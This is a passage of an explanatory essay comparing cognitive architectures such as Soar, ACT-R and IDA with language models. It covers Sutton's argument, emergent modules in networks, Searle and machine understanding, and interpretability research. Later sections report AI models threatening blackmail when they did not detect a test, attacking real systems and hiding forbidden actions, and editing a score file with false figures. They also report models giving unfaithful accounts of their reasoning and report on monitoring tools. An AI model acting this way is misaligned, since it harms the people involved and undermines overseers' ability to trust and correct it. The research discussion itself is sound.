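| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's behaviour in these games is evidence that generative systems can do more than react. It recorded game states in a compact notation of its own and listed moves in order, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first again. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened. Newell's problem spaces also consist of a description of states, a set of moves and a search through them, and here nobody had written these for the game in advance.

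Physics research can also involve long chains of steps. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of agents on complete research tasks, Astra at its maximum setting averaged 194 tool calls over 1.7 hours.

Rosenbloom could reply that this deliberation isn't part of the architecture. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers train reasoning models to produce intermediate text before they answer. The habit is therefore learned content, and a program around the model runs the model repeatedly. Rosenbloom's claim may still hold for a bare neural network. But Soar has no planning module either. Its planning comes from operators, impasses and some rules, and he counts an ability towards an architecture's power even if it needs a little content of this kind. If Soar gets credit for planning this way, it is difficult to deny some credit to a language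 model and the program that runs it.

His point about learning during use is stronger. Astra discovered how each game worked, but its parameters did not change during the test. What it learned was stored in its notes and preserved reasoning, and would be lost if the harness deleted them. By contrast, a Soar agent that forms a chunk adds a new rule to its own long-term memory. Language models can now learn during use, but they depend on a suitable external program to store what they learn.

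As the table shows, preserving the model's reasoning raised the score at low effort from 17.5% to 98%. More reasoning partly made up for the poorer memory, although the score was higher with no reasoning effort than with a little. The harness also complicates the comparison with earlier models. ARC Prize announced with the Astra results that it would report both conditions from then on, so the July scores probably came from the notes-only version. On equal terms, the score still rose substantially over the summer, from about 30% to 63%.

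### The case against building knowledge in

The need to write rules by hand has limited what systems built on cognitive architectures can do. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this approach was always likely to lose. He sees the same pattern throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a general method that uses much more computation overtakes the program.

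He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Over the course of one project, computing power is more or less fixed, so human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. Soon afterwards much more power becomes available, and programs full of human knowledge are often too complicated to take advantage of it. His examples include:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
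- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less.
- **Computer vision.** Neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

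Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for finding knowledge, chiefly search and learning. He argues that they should leave out the knowledge itself, including convenient ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, because the world is too complicated for anyone to specify that knowledge completely.

Much of this argument is about content, and Soar's designers could agree with a good deal of it. Their architecture is built around search and learns from the results. Its weakness is that it gains little knowledge from extra computation. On a computer a thousand times faster, an agent could look further ahead in the jug puzzle, but chunking would still only store conclusions that follow from the agent's existing rules. Reinforcement learning could benefit from more practice, but only by adjusting preferences among operators that a programmer had already defined.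 A language model, by contrast, acquires new facts and skills when it is trained with more computation and more text.

Sutton's history has limits as evidence for general methods. He selected cases in which general methods did best, and each was a single task with a clear measure of success and either plenty of data or a way to generate it. A theory of the whole mind has neither advantage. Sutton also acknowledges that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. Its standards for judging a position therefore came largely from people, even if search accounted for most of its strength.

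### A critic from inside the field

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, reached a similar verdict after years of building such systems. One was a simulated radio host that learned not to interrupt people or leave awkward pauses. Another helped Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) calls this approach "constructionist" because the researcher, like a construction worker, builds every module by hand.

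He argues that it has three limits. Human labour restricts how large and complex a system can become. The modules exchange information in fixed formats, which makes it hard for them to work closely together. And the system can't reorganise itself, so it learns only where a programmer has provided for learning. The radio host could improve its timing because its builders had given it modules for learning about timing.

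Integration is the most important of these for general intelligence. Attention, analogy and learning have to operate across the whole system, so a programmer can't easily add them later as another module. Thórisson and his colleagues spent a decade on a method for building large systems from many modules. It worked, but he judged the improvement over ordinary software development to be "at best linear", while the possible interactions between modules grew exponentially. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he recalls concluding that no existing method would lead to general AI at an acceptable speed.

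He proposed "constructivist" systems as the solution, rather than large neural networks. These systems would write and reorganise their own code, using perhaps hundreds of thousands of tiny components, each simple enough for the system itself to work out what that component did. His main working example was Loki, which took part in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005.

In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) gave nine architectures scores out of 20 for their handling of real time, limited resources, learning, and learning how to learn. Ikon Flux, the framework behind Loki, came first with 17. LIDA scored 15, Soar 7 and ACT-R 6. Thórisson and Helgasson asked why Soar, after 30 years of development, didn't have more powerful capabilities and practical uses, and called purely constructionist methods "doomed".

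The scores are a weak basis for that conclusion. They measure how well a design addresses each topic, and Thórisson and Helgasson admit that Ikon Flux had received little rigorous testing. LIDA's high mark reflects its written description more than its software, which still lacked several major parts four years later. Soar received no points for real-time operation because the passage of time does not affect its processing, yet TacAir-Soar had flown simulated aircraft in real time for 48 hours. To their credit, Thórisson and Helgasson gave only 8 points to Ymir, which Thórisson had designed.

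Thórisson's diagnosis has held up better than his proposed solution. The broadest systems of 2026 grew far beyond anything people could assemble by hand, but they did so through training. He had wanted transparent parts, whereas training fills a network with parameters that are very hard to interpret. Agents that rewrite their own control programs are closer to his proposal, though they depend on a language model to write the changes. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) still called for a new kind of system that would represent causes and build up its knowledge gradually and autonomously within a single architecture.

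### What designers still contribute

People also design learned systems, and the design can greatly affect how well they work. The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, is the clearest example. Keller and Eisenmann describe how earlier networks read a text one word at a time and compressed everything they had read into a memory of fixed size. By the end of a novel, such a network had lost most of the first chapters. Because the network read the words in order, developers also couldn't spread the work efficiently across many processors.

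A transformer processes a whole passage at once, so developers can train it on enormous collections of text. Its attention mechanism lets each word draw on the earlier ones, so "bat" loses its association with animals if "baseball" came before it. Sutton's supporters can fairly point out that nobody had to build a theory of grammar or reasoning into this design. It succeeded because it made learning at scale practical, and Sutton recommends structures that do this. Every system has some structure, so the dispute is about which structures to build.

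Computer vision is a harder case for Sutton's argument. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter to every part of an image. In an image of 100 × 100 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel needs 10,000 weights, and what it learns about an edge in one corner doesn't help it find the same edge in another. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels needs nine weights and works everywhere in the image. The designer has built in the fact that objects look much the same wherever they appear, which is a symmetry, and Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should leave out.

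Structure like this reduces the amount of data a system needs, so it is most valuable when data are scarce. It can also help a system handle situations outside its training. For example, built-in forgetting like ACT-R's would have prevented Centaur from remembering digits better than humans can.

The ARC harness is also designed structure. Preserving the model's reasoning added more than 35 points even at maximum effort. But this kind of memory has no built-in knowledge of mazes or guards, so it is closer to Sutton's general methods than to the thousands of rules in TacAir-Soar. On this evidence, designers of general systems should focus on mechanisms that work for any content, and add specific knowledge where training can't supply it.

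### Modules that nobody designed

Training can produce organisation that a designer might otherwise build by hand. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for separate groups of neurons, the simple units of a network, that handle different kinds of thinking. They tested six openly available models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain.

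Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers ran both versions through the model and gave every neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's output toward one answer over the other. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for the first sum and 0.5 for the second, and its gradient is 0.4, its score is 0.6. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and also influences the answer.

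For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons and compared the lists. The lists overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks from the same domain, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without being given the domains, largely reproduced the four groups.

The team then tested whether these neurons mattered. They took the most important neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and measured the model's accuracy on other tasks.

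| Source of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

When researchers altered a model's language neurons, it made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason. When they altered its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

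The groups might only reflect vocabulary, since social problems mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. To check this, Han and colleagues examined GPT-2, an older model that can represent such words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Controlling directly for similarity of meaning also left some of the overlap unexplained. These checks make the vocabulary explanation unlikely, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in much more than its ability to reason.

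One theory of why the brain has specialised regions is that they save energy. Language models aren't penalised for using more neurons, so saving energy can't explain specialisation in them. Han and colleagues suggest that separate groups of neurons prevent interference. A network following a detective story, for example, may need to track grammar, motives and the path of a bullet at the same time without mixing them up. Separation also protects old skills during training, because a change that improves arithmetic is less likely to damage grammar. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not test it.

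"Module" overstates what the researchers found, because even two tasks in the same domain shared fewer than half of their important neurons. The resemblance to the brain is also not fully independent evidence, since the models learned from text written by people, which may reflect how human minds divide up the world. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. They assigned those tasks to domains according to what each brain network is thought to do.

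The study weakens one reason to build modules by hand. If training on varied material separates grammar from physical reasoning, a programmer doesn't have to. The study has less bearing on the boundaries in Soar, ACT-R or the Common Model, which divide the mind by function into parts such as working memory, skills and facts. The researchers sorted tasks by subject matter and did not look for divisions by function.

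Dividing a system into parts by design may still make it easier to control. Some language models contain separate "experts", and a routing mechanism sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Developers adopted this design mainly to save computation. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which another team gave the experts brain-like specialities. The model reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer.

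## Understanding: what the machine grasps and what its builders learn

People who ask whether a machine "understands" often confuse whether the system understands what it deals with and whether building it helps people understand minds. The answers can differ. Centaur predicts human choices well without explaining them, while psychologists can learn something about memory from a small ACT-R model that nobody would say understands anything.

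### Four positions on machine understanding

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no program understands anything merely by running. His main examples were Roger Schank's programs for answering questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't state this.

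Searle imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and an English rule book for matching some shapes with others. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, even though he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for understanding. He accepted that some machines think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he attributed this to the brain's biological powers.

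Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, work outdoors and still understand no Chinese. His answer is less decisive than it sounds, because he assumes he would be aware of any understanding in the memorised system.

On the functional view, a system with the right organisation understands, whatever it is made of. James Moore and Allen Newell gave a simple version in 1974: a system understands a piece of knowledge if it uses that knowledge whenever appropriate. Zenon Pylyshyn's reply to Searle illustrates the main argument for this view. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that pass on exactly the same signals. The person would keep talking as before, but if Searle is right, their words could at some point stop meaning anything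 without anyone being able to detect it. Searle could accept this consequence, though most functionalists find it absurd. Functionalists, however, have difficulty specifying which organisation is the right one.

Stan Franklin looked for meaning in how an agent interacts with its environment. He held that real objects exist *as objects* only in the minds of agents, whose own perceptions, external and internal, give the objects meaning. An agent must sense an environment, pursue its own agenda and act in ways that affect what it will sense later, but it doesn't need a physical body. A payroll program isn't an agent, because the person running it is the one who acts, using the program as an instrument. A thermostat meets the conditions even though it can sense only temperature, so meeting them can't be much of an achievement by itself, and the range of things an agent can perceive and do must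 matter a great deal.

Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, lists "understanding" among what he calls cluster concepts. Such words refer to a loose collection of abilities, with no agreed subset that is necessary or sufficient. If so, "Does it understand?" may have no answer until someone specifies which abilities they mean. Sloman's later paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* makes the same case about consciousness. A sleepwalker who opens a door and goes downstairs seems conscious because he must see the door and the stairs, but he seems unconscious because he is asleep. In that paper, Sloman recommends replacing the single question with many questions about what different designs can do.

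Sloman holds that these abilities involve more than outward behaviour, since the processing inside a complex program can be far richer than its output shows. He also thinks what a symbol refers to depends partly on things outside the system. A thought is about the Eiffel Tower partly because of the thinker's causal links to it, and a belief about a distant object can become false without any change in the believer.

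### One message, two readers

Suppose a sailor writes, "My tour ends in June. My mother in San Diego has started dialysis three times a week, and I'm the only one who can drive her. Is there a post near her?" IDA matched emails to templates and scored vacancies against Navy policies. The comparison below is a thought experiment based on how IDA worked and what a current language model can do without tools.

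| Ability | IDA | Language model without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | That he wants a new post, and that San Diego matters, if the wording fits a template | That a post three hours away would be useless, and that a ship based in San Diego would be little better |
| Act on | Looks up his record, searches real vacancies and sends an offer | Writes a reply, but cannot see the vacancies and may invent one |
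| Revise | Considers other jobs if he refuses the offer or names another base | Changes its advice if his sister moves in with their mother, but only while that news remains in its prompt |
| Explain | Gives reasons based on the factors it scored | Gives detailed reasons, which may not be what produced its answer |

Searle would say that neither system knows what a mother is, because IDA matches features of the text and the language model performs arithmetic on numbers that stand for words. Better performance in any row of the table would not change his mind, and neither would connecting the model to the Navy's databases, since the records would only supply more symbols.

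A functionalist would see a large difference between IDA and the language model. By Moore and Newell's standard, IDA does not understand the mother's illness, because it never uses that information. The language model uses it to rule out distant posts and ships, and if connected to the vacancies, it could also use it to choose a job. The functionalist would then ask whether the model still took the dialysis into account ten messages later, when the conversation had turned to moving dates.

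Franklin's position gives the least expected result, because it favours IDA in one respect. IDA senses messages and database records, has a built-in drive to fill posts, and sends offers that bring new messages for it to read. On this view, "vacancy" has some meaning for IDA, though "mother" has none. A language model that answers one question and stops is more like the payroll program. The same model could qualify as an agent if it ran in a control loop with tools, memory and a standing task. But adding the loop gives the model no new knowledge of illness, so it is odd that it should determine whether words mean anything to the model.

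A human detailer has never seen this mother either, and knows about her only from text. Franklin could reply that the detailer has been ill, or has looked after someone who was, so he connects the word "sick" to his own perceptions. That is a plausible difference between the detailer and the model, but it weakens the requirement, because the detailer now needs to have perceived only something similar to what he is reading about.

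Sloman would keep the table and add more rows, but he wouldn't combine them into a total score. One new row might cover whether a system can detect that it lacks the distance from a base to the hospital. Another would cover whether its descriptions refer to real things. The Navy's database connects IDA's record of a job to a real post, so the record can change when someone fills the post. A vacancy that the language model invents has no such connection, even if the model writes well about San Diego.

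Sloman's position is the most useful of the four for deciding which system to trust with the sailor's request. It does not refute Searle, who could accept every row and still insist that understanding is something more. But Searle's position offers no way to distinguish a system that would send this sailor to sea from one that wouldn't.

### Changing a spider into an ant

A correct answer about the sailor's message might come from a chain of inferences or from a familiar pattern of words. Researchers can now sometimes tell which by changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its answer changes, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

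A language model processes text in layers. At each position in the text, every layer updates a long list of numbers, and the final list determines the next word. The researchers wanted to find out which words an intermediate list would make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in its list affected the final lists at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 passages to obtain a grid of numbers, J. They could then turn any intermediate list into a ranking of words:

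word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the intermediate list, norm adjusts its scale, W is the grid the model normally uses to turn its final list into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J is an averaged Jacobian, a grid that records how much each output changes with each input. Averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to say, rather than what it is about to say in one passage. The researchers call the resulting patterns the J-space.

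In the experiment, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it rose to the top of the ranking partway through the layers. This alone did not prove that the model had used the word, because the association between webs and the number 8 might have produced the answer directly, with "spider" as a by-product.

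The researchers therefore replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model answered 6, so a later step was using the animal's identity to work out the number of legs.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a further test, in which the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in four prompts. The model then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. If it had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same change would not have altered all four answers. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

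These results count against the claim that language models only repeat familiar word sequences. A functionalist could reasonably call the spider pattern a representation, because it plays the part that a thought of a spider would play in a person's reasoning. Searle could reply that the researchers had put a different symbol into the room and that the rules had then produced a different answer.

Another experiment supports Sloman's wish to split the concept up. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing a language and reasoning about which language it is therefore depended on different processes in the same system.

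The comparison with global workspace theory, on which LIDA is based, has limits. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's full architecture. The model has no clearly separate specialized processes competing to enter the workspace, and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating in loops. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments, unless researchers extend it.

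The work has also not had a fully independent test. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the report changed during their exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny probably improved the study, but they did not replicate it. Anthropic has released code so that others can try the method on openly available models.

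Many of the published examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Unwritten intermediate steps therefore probably matter at least as much in current models, though they may be organised differently.

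### Evidence that the understanding is shallow

Some well-known failures are out of date. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues reported that GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't fit it, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually follow one, so the explanation gave a misleading impression of the model's ability. But Anthropic's team found that Claude chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line, and that changing this word in the J-space changes the whole line. Results from *TheoPhysEval* and ARC's games also suggest that brittle performance is now much easier to find in weaker models than in the best ones.

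More troubling evidence comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. The model never threatened blackmail, but before it had written anything, its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail.

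The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged. An assistant that refrained from blackmail because of the harm to the executive should have refrained in both conditions. The test is also evidence of good comprehension, since the model correctly identified a contrived story. Removing several patterns at once may also have disturbed other processing. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge what a model understands about right and wrong from its answers in obvious tests.

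A model's account of its own reasoning can also be unreliable, which matters when a sailor asks why he didn't get the post. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reasoning models received multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

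Models of late 2026 still have this problem. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People also give mistaken accounts of why they did things, so an unreliable explanation does not prove a lack of understanding. But it does mean nobody can rely on the last row of the sailor table to find out how the model performed the other three.

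### Reading a rule trace and reading a network

When a Soar agent solves the water jug puzzle, its trace lists every tie, substate and preference in order. A reader can find the rule behind each line and the facts that matched its conditions. They can then change one of those facts, work out by hand what the agent should do, and run the agent to check.

Sloman points out that designers in general can work out what happens inside a system from the way they designed it, without having to guess from its behaviour. Nobody designed the steps by which a trained network answers a question, so its developers are closer to the position of psychologists, though they have the great advantage of being able to read and alter every number in the network.

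The spider experiment shows how much they can learn this way. It identified one intermediate step and showed that the model used it, which is what a reader would want from a single line of a trace. It did not reveal how the model got from webs to spiders, or from spiders to 8. A complete account would include those steps and the ones behind every other question the model can answer.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such an account, planning to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey reports that a complete account has proved difficult to achieve, and that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team also moved because Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators urgently needed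 to know why. The shift therefore doesn't show that the team considers a complete account impossible.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes its shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

One alternative to a complete account is to translate a network's activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to do this together. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model under study and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for closer reconstructions, so the description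 has to carry information about the original list.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, although they became more informative as it went on. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers had to confirm their case studies with other methods, because a fluent description can contain mistakes. Unlike a Soar trace, which records the process itself, these descriptions are a second system's translation of it. Lindsey says that tools of this general kind now support the monitors Anthropic runs on its models in use, but are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

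Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more hopeful about reading networks directly. Many researchers had concluded that networks squeeze unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The most famous such neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames such cases mostly on faults in early designs and on weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis and extends it to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

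In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped uncover hidden behaviour in models that researchers had altered. This supports Cammarata's claim that neurons often have recognisable functions.

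Knowing what each part does is far from knowing how the whole system works. TacAir-Soar's thousands of rules were all readable, but nobody could predict a long flight by reading them. Readable rules do let researchers trace a particular decision afterwards. In a trained network, researchers can trace only a few selected steps, with much more work and less certainty.

### What if the author wrote in the answer?

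A readable explanation can be worthless if it only repeats what the programmer supplied. When TacAir-Soar requested an authentication code from a pilot, its trace could show which rule produced the request. This fully explains the program's behaviour, but not how human pilots learn the procedure or remember it under pressure, because the developers had copied the procedure from a manual.

The names in a program can disguise this. Drew McDermott warned in the 1970s that a programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself and his readers that it understands. He suggested giving the routine a meaningless name and seeing whether it still seemed impressive. Sloman recommends McDermott's essay to everyone in the field and says that its arguments apply to every approach to AI. Renaming all of IDA's codelets with random letters would not change the offers it makes, but its procedure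 would look much less like a mind making a decision.

The objection is strong against models that only reproduce their instructions, but much weaker against models that produce results beyond them. For the jug puzzle, a programmer supplies the legal moves and the target, and the search finds the four-move solution. In ACT-R, no rule specifies that people slow down in the hippie experiment. The delay follows from the activation equation, which also has to account for other experiments. A fair way to judge a readable model is therefore to list what its author put in and check how much of the result is not on the list.

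By this standard, the J-space has an advantage. The links between webs, spiders and legs, and the shared store for intermediate results, emerged in training without anyone at Anthropic designing them. The researchers searched for patterns that could affect the model's output, so finding words was unsurprising. But the search did not guarantee that the same patterns would also carry the steps of silent reasoning, or that the model could still write fluently without them.

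McDermott's warning still applies when people interpret the words. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false figures, which Anthropic takes as a sign of the model's intentions. The word could also reflect how an observer would describe the act. Exchanging "spider" changed the number of legs, which was evidence for what that label meant, and "manipulation" needs a similar test before anyone treats it as a motive.

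Researchers can also learn something about minds in general from the J-space. Workspace theorists associate conscious access in the brain with signals that circulate between regions. In Claude, information that the model can report, reuse and reason with arises in a single pass through the layers, so not every possible design needs circulating signals for those abilities. Sloman wanted researchers to make this kind of comparison between designs. Experiments on brains would be needed to find out whether the human brain could manage without circulating signals.
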